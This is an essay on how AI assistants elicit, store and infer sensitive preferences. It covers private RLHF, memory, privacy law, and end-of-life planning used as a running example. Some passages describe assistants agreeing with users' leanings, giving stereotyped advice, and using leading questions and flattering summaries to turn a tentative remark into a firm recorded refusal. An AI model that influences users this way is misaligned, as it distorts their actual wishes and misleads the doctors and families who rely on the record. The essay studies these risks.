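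Results from 2026 are closer to ordinary training. In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 32 billion parameters. They measured how often a trained model favoured the same reply as the human rater in comparisons it had not seen. For a 3-billion-parameter model at ε = 1, the figure was 60.3% with uncorrected flipped labels, 63.6% with their method (PrivDPO), and 64.8% without privacy protection. For the largest model at ε = 0.5, it was 55.5% with uncorrected flipped labels and 65.2% with PrivDPO.

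The protection in this experiment was weaker than if raters had flipped their own labels, because the company doing the training still has the true choices. PrivDPO only limits what someone can learn about them from the trained model. An attack on an ordinary DPO model guessed raters' choices more accurately for comparisons used in training, with an advantage of 7 to 10 percentage points. PrivDPO kept that advantage below 1 point. Its update is mathematically equivalent to flipping each label and using the corrected loss, so a rater's device could in principle flip the labels before sending them to the company.

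Chowdhury and colleagues' 2023 analysis shows that privacy protection reduces accuracy less when users trust the company with their true labels. The loss shrinks in proportion to the number of labels if the company adds noise only once, during training, but only with the square root of that number if every device adds its own noise. In *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, Cho and Sun (2026) add privacy protection only while training the reward model and then derive the assistant from it. In their experiments, this worked better than earlier private methods.

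Flipping labels doesn't hide the prompt. Jiang and colleagues assume that prompts and replies are public and that only the choice between them is sensitive. That assumption is reasonable for a paid rater who judges summaries of public posts, but not for a user who asks how to refuse a ventilator without their mother finding out, because the question itself reveals the user's preference.

Protection also weakens when one person labels many comparisons. Twenty labels at ε = 1 each allow a total ε of 20. Keeping the total at 1 would require an ε of 0.05 per label, and the developer would need about 1,600 times as many labels as with no flipping. One label at ε = 1 would be more useful than all 20 at 0.05. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) also finds that flipping each label separately works poorly for protecting everything a user contributes. A developer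 who wants opinions on a sensitive subject may therefore do better to ask many people one question each.

### What the correction can't recover

The developer can correct for answers flipped by a device because the flip rate is known, but nobody knows how often people choose a reply they don't prefer. If 45% of raters choose A, it could be that 45% prefer it and everyone was honest, that 60% prefer it and a quarter of them hid this, or that 90% prefer it and half of them hid it. More labels wouldn't show which is right.

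Adding noise afterwards doesn't remove the bias from concealment. Suppose 60% of people want A, but concealment lowers the share who choose it to 45%. Random flips at ε = 1 then bring the received share to about 47.7%. Correcting for the flips returns the estimate to 45%, which is still below the 60% who wanted A.

In *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025) study labels that are both corrupted and randomised for privacy. The corruption can come before the privacy noise, much as a rater might give a false answer that a device then randomises, or after it. They prove that learning is harder when the corruption comes after the noise, at least in the linear models they analyse. False answers given before the noise are therefore easier to handle, but the developer still has no known rate to use in correcting for them.

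Noise could lead raters to choose more honestly, because they would know their device might flip the label. Wu, Jiang and their colleagues added noise to choices people had already made, so their experiments can't show whether this happens. The survey evidence on randomized response gives only limited reason to expect it.

### Checking a small sample in private

A developer could learn more by asking a small random group of raters in a more private way, for example on a form that doesn't require them to sign in. Suppose 45% of raters choose A in the usual panel, but 58% of 400 raters choose it on the private form. The margin of error on the second figure is about 5 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If people hide a preference for A but never for B, about 22% of those who would choose A in private are choosing B in the panel. The developer could use this rate to correct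 other comparisons on the same subject, if people conceal their preferences at a similar rate there.

A second sample could address skipped comparisons. In the earlier example, 300 raters left a blank, and those who answered favoured B by 400 to 300. The developer could randomly select 60 of the 300 who left a blank and offer them the private form. If all 60 answered and 90% chose A, the developer could reasonably credit 270 of the blanks to A and 30 to B. A would then lead by 570 to 430, close to the true split. If many of the 60 also refused the private form, the estimate would be much less certain. Neither sample would reach people who never joined the panel.

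Neither sample would be a true validation study, because no record shows which reply a person privately prefers. Some people may hide their preference on the private form too. Others may click at random, which would also move A's share from 45% towards 50%. The developer could check for random clicking by including a few comparisons in which one reply is obviously better. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that such checks don't suit feedback from ordinary users, because a platform can't control what they ask or make them repeat a choice. A paid panel would be easier to check, but its members may have less at stake than a user making a real medical decision.

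### Interviewing the user instead

An assistant can also learn a preference by interviewing the user. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) introduced an early version of this method, generative active task elicitation (GATE). A language model asks the user open-ended questions about how it should do a task, then uses the conversation to predict decisions the user would make. GATE is meant for "fuzzy" preferences, which people have trouble putting into instructions or conveying through a few examples.

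Later work has tried to improve the questions. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) cites two successors, STaR-GATE, which teaches language models to ask clarifying questions, and TO-GATE, which also works on how the models summarise the replies. Better questions could help a user who hasn't thought about ventilators, but they are less likely to help one who knows the answer and doesn't want to give it.

GATE's measure of success also makes concealment hard to detect, because it compares the model's predictions with decisions the user makes. A user who hides a wish during the interview can hide it in those decisions too, and the model would get a high score for predicting the respectable answer. Good results on this measure therefore don't show that the method works for sensitive preferences. A better test would randomly assign people to an interview or a private form, ask both groups about the same sensitive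 choice, and compare how often they refuse to answer and what they say.

Interviewing also requires a rule for what the user leaves out. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) instructs the model to use only preferences that the user stated and "neutral defaults" for the rest. This keeps the model from guessing at something the user chose not to mention. The rule works well for the tone of an explanation, but an end-of-life document has no neutral default for ventilators. If the assistant fills the gap with "provide all treatment", it chooses the answer the family wants.

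## Named users, memory and inference

A survey researcher who wants to know how many people would refuse a ventilator can delete respondents' names once the answers are in, but an assistant drafting one person's end-of-life document has to know what that person wants. Adding random noise to the answer doesn't help, because it hides the true answer from the assistant too. The assistant usually stores the answer in an account under the user's name and may act on it months later in a task unrelated to medical care.

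This makes a truthful answer risky for longer. A user has to guess who will have access to their account next year and what the company will have added to the assistant by then, while a survey respondent mainly has to consider who could see the answer before the researcher removes the names.

### Following one answer through an account

Suppose the user in the running example tells the assistant that they would refuse a ventilator and that their mother must not find out. That answer is now in the chat history, where anyone who can open the account can read it. A user who thinks of this beforehand can choose a temporary chat, which stays out of the history but isn't deleted immediately. Anthropic keeps such chats with its assistant, Claude, for 30 days by default, according to its article *Use incognito chats*.

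The assistant may also save the answer as a memory, a note that it can use in later conversations. When OpenAI introduced memories in 2024, ChatGPT relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember something. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a newer system, launched in June 2026, that builds memories in the background from many conversations without being asked. It could combine a question about hospice care in March with one about disagreeing with a devout mother in April, then infer and save a wish that the user never stated.

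OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a separate memory made from it. Claude's memories also survive the deletion of a chat, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

Suppose the user plans a holiday on the family tablet with their mother beside them. If the assistant mentions the user's care plans while suggesting somewhere restful, she learns about them without looking. ChatGPT users can now lock a conversation with a PIN, which hides it from the history and from search. But the lock doesn't change how OpenAI stores the conversation or uses it for training, according to Tronco's *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN* (2026). It also doesn't remove anything ChatGPT remembered before the user locked the chat. A user who locks it after finishing the document may therefore hide the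 conversation but leave the memory in use elsewhere.

An assistant can also learn sensitive details from connected apps. If it has access to the user's email, it can find an appointment with a palliative care nurse that the user never mentioned. Remembered details can also reach other people and services. OpenAI says that ChatGPT may use them, including dietary preferences, to word a web search. Claude uses the same memory in chat and in Cowork, a tool that carries out longer tasks, so a wish that the user has allowed it to remember could affect an email it drafts to relatives. Google tells users who want to remove a fact from Gemini to delete every chat that contains it and disconnect the app it came from. If they do only one of these, Gemini may find the fact again.

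A court can also demand the record. Anthropic says it may keep content when the law requires it. In 2025, a US judge in *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chats that users had deleted, and the order stood for several months. If relatives went to court over the user's treatment, the chat might become evidence. The chat could help the user by showing what they wanted, but it could also show the family what the user had written about them.

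### What the companies say and what memories contain

All three companies are more cautious about health than about most subjects. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asks. Anthropic announced a stricter rule for Claude on 25 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude's memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026). Claude doesn't save information about topics such as health, religion or politics unless the user turns on a setting, and it never saves some details, including criminal history and immigration status. Google's *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) says that Gemini aims to avoid unprompted assumptions about health but will discuss it if asked.

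The table summarises what the companies told users in 2026. Google's statements are from early in the year.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive details | Can appear in memory if the user shares them | Saved only if the user turns on a setting | No unprompted assumptions about health |
| What the user can see | A summary that may leave things out, and some of the sources behind a reply | Every saved topic | Answers to questions about what it knows, which may be incomplete |
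| What the user must do to remove a detail | Delete the memory, the chat and any file that contains it, and disconnect any app that does | Delete the memory and the chat separately | Delete the chats and disconnect the app |
| How to avoid leaving a memory | Temporary chat | Incognito chat, or memory turned off for that chat | Temporary chat |

Claude's setting covers all sensitive topics at once. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a gluten allergy that Claude can consider when suggesting recipes. A user who turns on the setting for that reason also allows Claude to save their religion, politics and wishes about ventilators. They see a notice each time Claude saves such a detail and can delete individual entries. Even with the setting off, paying users can ask Claude to search their old conversations, so the ventilator answer remains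 easy to find.

Gemini uses past chats by default, even for people who decline to connect their apps, according to Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence*.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) checked some of these promises against real accounts, using 2,050 ChatGPT memories donated by users in the United States and Europe. Only 4% followed an explicit request to remember something. About 7% contained information in the categories that European law protects most strongly, usually about health. Of the 65 participants who had any memories, 54% had at least one of this kind. These figures are approximate, because a language model labelled the memories and agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on average.

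Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* is a quicker analysis of 12,112 memories from 766 users. About 65% of the memories held nothing more sensitive than a preference or a work project. But some listed psychiatric drugs with their doses, and 5.8% identified people other than the user, such as children, spouses and former partners. In the end-of-life example, ChatGPT might store the mother's name and faith, and she would have no way of knowing. Garimella also points out that anyone wanting a quick view of a person's life would choose the memory file over years of chats, because the system has already picked out what seems important.

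Both studies looked at ChatGPT's older list of separate notes, so they can't show how often the system launched in June 2026 stores such details. But they do show that an instruction not to store something doesn't always work.

### Sensitive data in European law

Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids organisations to process "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. These categories include health, religious and philosophical beliefs, political opinions, ethnic origin, trade union membership, sex life and sexual orientation.

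This list differs from what people hesitate to say. It includes religion as a special category but leaves out income, yet in the German survey described in the first section, more than a fifth of respondents withheld their household income and fewer than 1% withheld their religious denomination. An assistant that followed only the legal list would take great care with a user's church membership but treat their debts like any other personal detail.

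Article 9 can also cover information that someone could work out from other data. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law under which an anti-corruption authority published declarations of interests online, including partners' names. The court held that a partner's name can indirectly reveal sexual orientation, so Article 9 applied. In a 2023 case about Meta's collection of data from other websites and apps, the court added that Article 9's ban doesn't depend on whether the revealed information is correct or whether the company was trying to obtain it.

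By that reasoning, Article 9 could cover an assistant's note that a user has been reading about hospice care and fears their devout mother's reaction. That would hold even if the user had never stated a wish or the assistant had guessed wrongly. But those rulings concerned a public register and a social network. Chatbot users type the information deliberately, and it is less clear when typing it amounts to explicit consent to the assistant storing it long term.

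The GDPR also lets people ask a company for a copy of their data and, in many cases, have it corrected or deleted. Participants in Dash and colleagues' study obtained their ChatGPT histories this way. The mother in the example would have similar rights over information about her, but she couldn't use them if she didn't know the information existed.

### Guessing instead of asking

An assistant could avoid an awkward question by inferring the answer from what the user has already written. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) studied how people react to this. Twenty people chatted for about a month with "Day", a chatbot that behaved like a friend and whose instructions did not mention values. They sent an average of 159 messages each, about subjects such as work, food and relationships. A language model then mapped the topics they had discussed, answered moral and personal questions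 in their voice, and predicted how they would complete a 57-item survey of values.

Participants rated four sets of answers without knowing how the researchers had produced them. Answers based on their chats averaged 77% on a scale from 0% ("not like me at all") to 100% ("very much like me"). Answers based on their own survey responses averaged 73%, answers from a random persona 51%, and answers designed to be their opposite 35%. In a separate blind comparison of charts, 15 of the 20 participants preferred the profile from their own survey responses to the one the model predicted.

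By the end, 13 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values. Yun and colleagues caution that a persuasive explanation may have influenced these judgements. The model also consistently overestimated how much participants valued independence and underestimated how much they valued tradition. In the end-of-life example, a similar error could lead an assistant to assume that a user would refuse treatment and disregard their family's faith, even if that faith mattered greatly to them.

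Many participants were impressed but uneasy. One said that Day had seemed like a person but had been "taking notes" in the background. Participants often wanted the map of their conversations to be accurate for themselves but to reveal less if they showed it to an employer, friends or family. Seventeen of the 20 were worried about companies building profiles of people's values. The participants were all in their twenties, and the researchers recruited them through their own networks, so older users planning for the end of life might react differently.

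Models can also detect more specific preferences from hints. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, gave models long conversation histories from 50 invented people, with 1,000 preferences to find. A user with hay fever might say so directly, mention sneezing in an email they want polished, or describe watery eyes on windy days and ask for tablets that won't make them sleepy. The researchers then asked the models about these preferences.

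| How the user expressed the preference | Gemini 3.1 Flash recalled it | Claude 4.6 Sonnet recalled it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated it directly | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Mentioned it in passing | 56.1% | 49.0% |
| Only implied it | 80.9% | 80.4% |

Both models did better with implied preferences than with passing mentions, probably because the hints came in conversations about closely related subjects. Similarly, a model may detect a user's preference more easily from several questions about hospice care than from a single mention in a request for help with an email.

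A model that remembers a preference doesn't always use it. It might recall a user's hay fever when asked, then plan a spring picnic without considering pollen. Even the best systems acted on only about two thirds of the preferences they recalled, and the rate was lowest for health and therapy. A user who lets an assistant keep a medical detail may therefore take the privacy risk without getting the benefit. Newer models may do better on both tests. However, another language model wrote the test conversations and made each hint point to a definite preference. Real users' preferences are harder to infer, since someone who asks about hospice care may be asking for a neighbour.

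Venkatachary gives examples of such mistakes from Google's testing. Gemini might see a receipt for heavy metal concert tickets and conclude that the user likes the music, when the tickets were a present for the user's brother. It might suggest an anniversary dinner to someone who has divorced, or recommend a steakhouse a week after the user said they don't usually eat steak. An assistant could get a medical preference wrong in all of these ways.

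Models are better at guessing facts about people, such as where they live. Yun and colleagues cite research by Staab and colleagues, who found that models could infer sensitive personal attributes from ordinary text almost as well as humans, at a fraction of the cost. At that cost, a company could run such guesses on every user. But unlike a home town, a settled wish about ventilators may not exist before anyone asks about it, so a model may have nothing to discover.

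Dash and colleagues tested a defence that rewords a user's question before the assistant receives it. More than 94% of their reworded questions kept a model from linking sensitive information to the user, while staying close to the original meaning. This could work for a general question about hospice care, but a user who wants help refusing a ventilator has to mention the refusal.

### The errors of asking and guessing

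The table uses the same invented group of 1,000 users as the section on refusals, 200 of whom hold a stigmatised preference. The first column shows the results if the assistant asks and makes skipping easy, and the second shows the results if a model instead guesses everyone's preference and is right 90% of the time.

| | Asking | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Holders recorded correctly | 70 | 180 |
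| Holders recorded wrongly | 30 | 20 |
| Holders left blank | 100 | 0 |
| Other users recorded correctly | 760 | 720 |
| Other users recorded wrongly | 0 | 80 |
| Other users left blank | 40 | 0 |

Guessing increases the assistant's correct records from 830 to 900, but it also increases the wrong ones from 30 to 100. Of the 260 users the model marks as holding the preference, 80 (31%) don't hold it. If the assistant acted on these guesses in medical documents, it would write refusals for 80 people who wanted treatment.

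Many of the correct guesses are also a problem. If the model is equally accurate however people responded when asked, 117 of the 180 it correctly identifies as having the preference would be people who skipped the question or denied the preference. They chose not to tell the assistant, and guessing overrides that choice.

Asking also shows the assistant where it lacks information. The 100 holders and 40 other users who skip leave blanks that the assistant can handle with care. If the assistant guesses instead, it fills every blank, and a wrong guess looks the same as a right one unless it records how it got each answer. A guess can still help the assistant decide which subjects to raise gently, but it is much less suitable as an entry in a document that doctors will follow.

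### When a true disclosure makes advice worse

Some autistic people tell chatbots that they are autistic, hoping for social advice that suits them better. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) tested how this disclosure affects the advice. They wrote a dilemma for each of 12 common stereotypes about autistic people, such as being introverted or uninterested in romance. In one, someone is deciding whether to join colleagues for drinks after a tiring day. They used six language models to help turn each dilemma into 120 variations.

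Wohn and colleagues first checked that the dilemmas measured the stereotypes. For example, they compared the advice given to users who said they were introverted with that given to users who said they were extroverted. They then compared the advice with and without a statement that the user was autistic. In total, they collected 345,000 responses.

Disclosing autism significantly changed the advice in 36 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype. The largest effect was on social invitations. Claude 3.5 Haiku advised declining in 74.4% of cases when users had said they were autistic, compared with 15.5% when they hadn't. Across the six models, disclosure made this advice about 2.4 times as likely on average. After disclosure, most models were also more likely to advise users to stick with familiar choices, avoid confrontations and stay home instead of going on a date. Disclosure made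 little difference in dilemmas about honesty or low intelligence.

Different advice isn't always worse. An exhausted autistic user may be glad to hear that staying home is fine. Some of the 11 autistic adults the researchers interviewed found the cautious advice affirming, while others found it infantilising or worried it would discourage people from meeting their social needs. One said it "takes a statistic and smears it across everybody". The dilemmas have no known right answers. The models tested were also much older than those in use at the end of 2026, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current assistants.

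Still, the study shows a risk of honesty that surveys don't have. Revealing a diagnosis in a survey makes the results more accurate and doesn't affect the respondent's life, but a user who reveals one to an assistant may get advice based on what people assume about the diagnosis. That gives the user a reason to hide it even if the assistant never tells anyone else.

Memory can make this problem harder to notice. A user who mentioned autism once, in a chat about sensory problems, might get more cautious dating advice a year later without connecting the two. Similarly, if the user in the end-of-life example says they would refuse a ventilator, an assistant might later give them more pessimistic advice about a routine operation. Nobody seems to have tested this, but developers could ask the same medical questions with and without the stored wish. Some assistants let users make a rough comparison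 themselves, as Google does by letting them regenerate a Gemini reply without personalisation.

### Contextual integrity

In 2004, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed an account of privacy called contextual integrity. On this view, people give information under the norms of a particular setting, and a later use respects their privacy if it follows those norms. To judge a flow of information, an analyst asks who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is sent.

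For example, a patient who tells a doctor that they would refuse a ventilator expects the doctor to inform the intensive care team. Telling the patient's employer would violate the norm, even though the patient chose to share the information with the doctor. The theory explains why a user can willingly tell an assistant something and still object to what is later done with it.

| Later use of the ventilator answer | Does it fit the terms on which the user gave it? |
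|---|---|
| Completing the end-of-life document | Yes |
| Answering a question about feeding tubes for the same document | Probably |
| Adjusting advice about a routine operation | Unclear, since the user may have been thinking only of a terminal illness |
| Shaping a holiday suggestion on a shared tablet | No |
| Training a future model | Only if the user knew about this and agreed |

Memory makes these norms harder to follow because people use one assistant for many purposes. They can tell a doctor, an accountant and a friend different things and expect each to keep to their own subject. In Garimella's example, a detail from a chat about dinner resurfaces when the user asks for help with work or money. A rule about which topics to store wouldn't fully solve this, since even a harmless detail can turn up in the wrong place. For example, a user might want the date of a hospital visit in their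 calendar but not in a message to their mother.

Inferred information is harder to judge because the user never shared it, so there are no agreed terms for its use. The user asked about hospice care to learn about it, and never stated the wish about ventilators that the assistant infers from those questions. The safest reading is that the terms on which the user asked the questions still apply, so the assistant may use the questions to explain hospice care but not to record a wish.

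The theory also depends on people agreeing about the norms. The user's relatives and others in their community may believe that an adult child owes the family such news. Nissenbaum judges a norm by whether it serves the purpose of the setting. If the purpose of medical planning is to treat patients as they would want, the user's wish for secrecy should prevail, at least until doctors need the document. Someone who thinks families should make these decisions together would describe the purpose differently, and the theory alone doesn't settle that disagreement.

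Claude and ChatGPT already let users roughly separate contexts by grouping conversations into projects. A user could keep all medical planning in one project, for example. But the separation may not be complete by default. According to Anthropic, when memory is on, Claude can use what it learns in a project in chats outside it, unless the user turns off a setting for that project.

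## When asking changes the preference

Most research on sensitive questions assumes that people already have an answer, which they may give, hide or withhold. Blair and colleagues make this assumption explicit in their model, where each person has one true value before anyone asks. They note that the model fails for people who hold no specific attitude, even if they would still answer, and for people with more than one true answer.

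It is safe to assume that a person already has an answer before being asked about most past behaviour, such as voting. The assumption is less safe for wishes about a situation the person has never been in, such as being unable to breathe without a machine, because the question may help to create those wishes.

### Preferences made on the spot

Psychologists call a preference constructed when a person forms it in response to being asked. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic reviews the experiments behind this idea and borrows a story from Tversky and Thaler about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "they ain't nothing till I call them." Survey researchers who try to correct for bias treat people like the first umpire, who reports something real but may get it wrong. Slovic argues that people often behave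 more like the third, whose call creates the result, especially when the options are complex and unfamiliar, as surgical treatments are.

In the classic study, *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) showed 173 male students pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both were worth about $3.95 on average. The students chose which bet they would rather play, and about an hour later they named the lowest price they would accept for each.

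Someone who prefers the safer bet should ask a higher price for it. But 127 of the students (73%) put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. They rated their preferences as just as strong when they reversed them as when they didn't, so they weren't simply indifferent. Lichtenstein and Slovic explain that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. People who choose between two bets have no such starting point, so they focus more on the odds.

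Slovic warns against assuming that the students' choices showed their true preferences and that pricing distorted them, since nothing in the data favours the choices over the prices. Economists eventually eliminated the reversals, but only in markets where people made the same kind of decision repeatedly, got feedback and lost money for being inconsistent, and nobody gets that kind of practice at deciding whether to refuse a ventilator.

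Slovic also describes an experiment that is closer to sensitive questions. When Irwin and colleagues asked people to choose between cleaner air and a better computer, they tended to choose the air, but they put a higher cash value on the computer. Choosing makes people look for reasons, and the reasons for clean air sound nobler. This resembles social desirability bias, except that people need not be hiding anything. An assistant that asks users to justify a medical choice may similarly push them towards whichever option is easier to defend.

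### How a form changes end-of-life choices

In *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*, Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues gave real advance directives, which are legal documents, to 132 people aged 50 or over with incurable lung and chest diseases. All the forms listed the same options, but some already had comfort care marked, some had life extension marked, and some had nothing marked. Patients could cross out a marked option and initial another. A larger trial, *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020), repeated the experiment with 515 patients. The table covers those who returned a completed form.

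| Option already marked | Chose comfort care, first trial | Chose comfort care, larger trial |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort care | 77% | 63.5% |
| None | 61% | 49.5% |
| Life extension | 43% | 37.5% |

These figures give a rough idea of how many patients had a firm preference. Assuming that marking an option never made anyone less likely to choose it, about 43% of patients in the first trial would have chosen comfort care on any form, 23% would not have chosen it on any form, and the choices of the remaining 34% would have depended on which option was marked. In the larger trial, that last group was 26%. So most patients seem to have had a firm preference, but a large minority did not.

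In the first trial, the differences for mechanical ventilation were in the same direction but not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). *Structuring healthcare advance directives* found a similar pattern among Chinese cancer patients. In that study, 66% kept life extension when it was already marked, while 37.2% chose it when nothing was marked.

Some patients may have taken the mark as medical advice or found it tiresome to change. Halpern and colleagues therefore telephoned the patients afterwards, explained what the form had done and offered to let them change their choices. Only two of 95 wanted to reconsider, and neither changed their treatment choices. The patients may have been content with their choices, but a valid form also needed two witnesses or a notary, which may have put people off completing another.

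An assistant that drafts an end-of-life document is in the same position as the designers of these forms. If it writes "provide all treatment" as a placeholder and asks the user to check the draft, some users will keep that instruction even though they would also have kept the opposite instruction.

### Three reasons for the same hesitant reply

Suppose the assistant asks about ventilators and the user types, "I suppose they should do what they can. It's hard to say." The user may be hiding a preference, may not have decided, or may be avoiding thinking about the question.

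| User | What lies behind the reply | Useful next step |
|---|---|---|
| Knows and hides | Would refuse a ventilator but fears that the family will read the answer | Explain who can see it and how to complete that part privately |
| Undecided | Has never thought about it, or sees good reasons on both sides | Explain what a ventilator does, ask what matters most, and mark the section as undecided |
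| Avoids knowing | Finds the subject too frightening, or suspects an answer that would bring guilt | Stop, offer to return to it, and mention that the user can name someone to decide |

The wrong response to a user who hasn't stated a preference can do harm. A user who is hiding a wish doesn't need an explanation of ventilators, and more questions will add pressure to invent an answer. Privacy won't help a user who hasn't decided. Someone who is avoiding the subject may say anything to end the conversation, and the assistant would then record that as their preference.

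Blair and colleagues' theory covers people who won't admit something even to themselves, because it counts the self as an audience. But they think it probably doesn't cover attitudes that people can't report because they are unaware of them. A user who avoids the subject may be close to the line between these two cases.

The assistant usually can't tell from the user's words which kind of user it has. Without asking why they hesitated, it could offer to explain what a ventilator involves, let them fill in that part alone, or leave it for another day. The forms in Halpern and colleagues' trial also had a separate section for naming someone to make medical decisions, so a person could complete that section without deciding about treatment. The user in the running example would need to choose their decision-maker carefully.

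Leaving someone undecided isn't neutral either. *Value Placed on Comfort vs Life Prolongation Among Patients* describes a survey that asked people on long-term dialysis whether they would value comfort or a longer life if they became seriously ill. Patients who were unsure received end-of-life care more like that of patients who valued a longer life than that of patients who valued comfort. But most patients who died had relatively intensive treatment whatever they had answered, so a clear answer might not have changed their care.

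### Opinions after an AI interview

A conversation can influence an undecided person more subtly than a box marked in advance, because the person supplies the reasons. *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys* (Austin, Hohe and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking 2,243 people in the United States about higher tariffs and a legal route for undocumented immigrants to stay in the country.

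Researchers randomly assigned people to one of five versions. One group only chose answers on a seven-point scale. A second chose an answer and then explained it by answering a fixed question, "Why do you hold this position on this issue?" A third chose an answer and then discussed it with an AI interviewer. A fourth had the interview first and then chose an answer, and a fifth had only the interview. The AI's instructions allowed up to three follow-up questions and ruled out leading ones.

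People gave fuller explanations to the AI than in response to the fixed question. Their answers were about 70 words longer on immigration and 57 words longer on tariffs, which more than doubled their length. They also gave on average 0.75 more reasons on immigration and 0.63 more on tariffs.

After some unrelated questions, Austin and colleagues asked participants to answer on the scale again. The table shows how much more the answers changed in two of the groups than among people who had never explained themselves.

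| Change compared with no explanation | Fixed "why" question | AI interview |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a different answer on immigration | +6 points | +13 points |
| Gave a different answer on tariffs | +3 points | +8 points |
| Moved away from the middle on immigration | +0.057 steps | +0.064 steps |
| Moved away from the middle on tariffs | +0.024 steps | +0.045 steps |

People did move towards the extremes, but only very slightly. The average shift was 0.064 steps, as if about six people in 100 had moved one step further from the middle and everyone else had stayed put. On immigration, the fixed question had nearly the same estimated effect, though neither of its effects on extremity was statistically certain. Explaining an opinion may therefore cause much of this movement, whether or not an AI asks for the explanation. The AI more clearly made people change their answers, whether or not the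 new answers were more extreme.

People interviewed before choosing an answer were 0.35 steps more supportive of the immigration proposal than people who chose first, but there was no such difference on tariffs. The AI seldom appeared to argue with people. A language model that reviewed the transcripts flagged pushback in about 5% of them, and many of those cases were only requests for examples. Austin and colleagues conclude that researchers have no clear way to tell whether the quick answer or the considered one is the "true" attitude.

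Both topics had been prominent in an election a month earlier, so many respondents had probably already made up their minds. A user who has never thought about ventilators might be easier to influence, but the experiment can't show that.

### Values after talking with a language model

An assistant can also influence what people care about while they decide. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reports an experiment in which 200 US adults wrote advice on three real dilemmas posted by strangers. One poster had to choose between taking a better job in another city and staying where their partner was happy.

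Participants handled the first and third dilemmas alone. For the second, 150 of them talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the other 50 read a fixed text that the same models had helped produce. The models had instructions to act as a "thinking partner", without recommending an action or promoting any value.

After each dilemma, participants filled in a questionnaire about their values, with items rated from 1 to 6. Rahman and colleagues subtracted the importance people gave to social concerns, such as tradition and the welfare of others, from the importance they gave to personal ones, such as success and independence. Talking to a model raised this score by 0.31 to 0.43 points compared with reading the fixed text. The increase, 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, is about as large as the effects of experiments designed to change people's values. Most of it came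 from ambition and status, while participants' raw ratings of concern for others hardly fell.

The shift didn't last, and the groups no longer differed detectably by the end of the third dilemma, which took about six minutes. The experiment took about half an hour, and Rahman and colleagues didn't follow up with participants, so it can't show what happens when someone uses an assistant every day. The conversations took nearly four minutes longer than reading, and the extra time to think could explain some of the effect. Participants were also advising strangers and might respond differently when the decision is their own.

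A chatbot's persuasion can outlast the conversation. Rahman and colleagues cite research by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgements changed them for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect.

Even a brief shift in preference matters if the assistant saves the answer before the shift passes. A user who completes an end-of-life care document right after talking through the subject might give their family's feelings less weight than they would an hour later, and the document would still reflect that choice after the mood had passed.

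### From a tentative remark to a recorded value

Suppose an undecided user says, "I don't think I'd want to be on machines forever." The assistant could turn this into a firm refusal without anyone lying:

1. It asks, "Why is avoiding machines important to you?" The question takes for granted that it is important, as leading questions do, and the user remembers an uncle who spent weeks on a ventilator.
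2. It summarises: "You value your dignity and independence." The description is flattering, so the user has little reason to correct it.
3. The user asks whether refusing would be reasonable, and the assistant agrees warmly.
4. It saves the note "Would refuse a ventilator." The word "forever" has disappeared.

No experiment has tested this whole sequence, but there is some evidence for its parts. Respondents in Austin and colleagues' study sometimes changed their answers after explaining them. Those in Barari and colleagues' survey tended to accept a chatbot's classification even when it was wrong. Rahman and colleagues found that people's written advice reused words and ideas from their own conversation with the model. They also cite research suggesting that people come to believe what they have written for an audience, but in their experiment the amount of reuse didn't predict whose values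 shifted.

The assistant's agreement is a particular risk because language models tend to support whatever view a user leans towards. Rahman and colleagues guarded against this by starting every conversation with the same neutral message, so participants couldn't open with their opinion. An assistant can't control how its users begin, but it can keep their exact words in its notes. For example, "not on machines forever" leaves open whether the user would accept a ventilator for a week, which a doctor would need to know.

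### Telling clarification from influence

A preference can have value even if a conversation helped to form it. Slovic quotes a proposal that people who ask about complex values should work "as architects" rather than archaeologists, helping others to build a view they can defend. He also describes the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument about informed consent, which is that if doctors inevitably help patients to construct their preferences, they should do so consciously and without dominating the patient. On this view, an undecided user who learns what a ventilator involves and thinks about it may end up with a better preference than the one they would have given immediately.

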